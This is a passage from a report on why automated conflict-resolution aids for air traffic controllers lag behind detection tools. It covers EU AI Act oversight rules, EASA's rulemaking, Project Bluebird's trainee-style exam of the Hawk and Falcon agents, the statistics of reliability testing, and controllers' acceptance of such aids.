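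Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article affects air traffic control indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that new aviation rules on AI take account of these and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. EASA drafts those rules. Its terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences among those the agency intends to amend.

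The work is unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards on the reliability of AI, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to each area of aviation. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council approved changes in June to simplify some of the AI rules, but EASA still described the route through Article 108 in September. Until the aviation rules take effect, Article 14 will have little direct influence on the design of an aid for controllers.

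In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has training, clear responsibility, and a workable way to override the system and recover from its failures. This matters for a single unexplained recommendation because an accept button gives the controller formal control but no help in judging the advice.

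### Testing an AI agent like a trainee

Before approving a resolution aid, a regulator would need evidence that its advice is safe. Engineers can test a detection program on recorded traffic, because warnings that nobody sees don't affect the traffic. A resolution program is harder to test this way. Once it turns an aircraft, the rest of the recording may no longer be realistic, because pilots and controllers would have responded to the turn. Researchers therefore need a simulator and a standard for judging what the program does in it.

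*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Bluebird adapted its standard for software agents from a five-month course that NATS gives new trainee controllers under UK regulations. The course uses a fictional sector called Medway. Over a year, the researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course an agent should have to pass.

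An agent can practise on about 30 exercises, but its developers do not see the exam exercises in advance. In the exam, an instructor watches the agent control traffic in three half-hour simulations, grades each skill on a four-point scale and writes a report. A qualified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory, and the agent passes only if all of them are. The exam covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors. It omits radio communication and human factors because the agents send their instructions straight to the simulator.

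To check whether instructors agree, the researchers also had at least seven of them independently mark each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), far higher than chance would produce, and they agreed as well about agents as about trainees. This weakens the claim that resolution has no agreed standard. Instructors can recognise good control fairly consistently, but nobody has yet turned their judgement into a formula that a program could optimise.

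The researchers tested the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, then revised Hawk and retested it. The table shows which skills the assessor found satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk's improvement shows how useful the written reports can be. The first reports criticised Hawk for its short-term plans and for aircraft leaving the sector at the wrong level. The developers changed Hawk to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level.

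Falcon's safety was unsatisfactory even though it lost no separation in its exercises. Trainees must ensure separation, meaning that the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. If a controller lets an aircraft climb towards another's level, intending to stop it in time, the plan may work, but it depends on the radio and on a prompt response from the pilot. The assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction by Hawk, again without any aircraft coming too close. A detection program counts losses of separation, so it would have given both agents full marks.

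The exam is a much better test than a count of resolved conflicts, but it covers only the first stage of a controller's training. It leaves out the rule on odd and even flight levels for opposite directions, which the FAA's aid got wrong in 2013. The researchers also checked their simulator against the training college's simulator, not against real flights. Aircraft positions in the two simulators matched to within about a quarter of a mile on average.

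Three half-hour exercises also say little about rare errors. If a system has no failures in T hours of testing, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly:

3 / T failures per hour

Falcon's hour and a half without a loss of separation is therefore consistent with as many as two losses an hour. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, researchers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred sectors produce that much recorded traffic in about four months, which is very useful for testing detection. To test resolution, researchers would have to simulate those hours, including realistic mistakes by pilots and equipment. The National Research Council panel also warned that calculated reliability leaves out failures nobody has imagined. Its example was a construction worker whose digger cut the power to New York's approach control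 centre.

The difficulty of testing has held back at least one system, AutoResolver, because NASA judged it unsafe to let the system control live traffic. Testing is less of an obstacle for an aid that only makes suggestions, since controllers can try it in shadow mode.

Carvell and colleagues blame slow progress largely on academic researchers, who simplify air traffic control to suit their methods. This explanation is plausible for simulations in which every pilot obeys immediately, but it fits PARR and CORA less well because they came from organisations that worked closely with controllers.

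### Is low acceptance a cause or a symptom?

De Rooij and colleagues cite research suggesting that controllers are reluctant to accept aids that make decisions. If this reluctance were the main reason automated resolution lags behind detection, we would expect controllers' opposition to have ended the resolution programmes, and detection tools to have done poorly when controllers ignored them.

The record fits neither expectation well. AERA lost its computer system because costs rose, and Maastricht withdrew VERA's advice because it was unreliable. Many controllers neglected URET's conflict warnings, but it still spread across American control centres because it was useful for other things. A resolution aid with similar practical benefits might also have stayed in use despite some indifference from controllers.

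The complaints about AWARE also seem to come from the tool being unfinished. Controllers objected that it lacked local rules, allowed poorly for speed restrictions, and suggested climbs that aircraft near their performance limits would struggle to make. But they were interested in the idea. They wanted to test their own solutions and to see several options when they had time, and some would accept one clear answer when busy if they trusted the system. In an earlier experiment by de Rooij's group, six controllers accepted an arrangement that let them hand whole flights over to automation, but they then seemed to pay less attention to those flights.

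Better tools would probably not remove all of controllers' resistance. MUFASA's controllers refused a quarter of their own past solutions, and controllers in other studies disliked giving up decisions they enjoyed making. These findings suggest that controllers' reluctance has some effect regardless of how good the tools are. But the findings come from simulators and surveys, and there is no clear case of a reliable resolution aid that failed because controllers would not use it.

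Most of the delay in giving controllers advice therefore probably comes from technical problems, especially poor predictions and the difficulty of fitting a solution into the surrounding traffic. Responsibility and testing become more important when software would act by itself. The lack of an agreed objective matters mainly because it gives controllers reasons to refuse safe advice. Money also contributed to the delay, at least in AERA's case.
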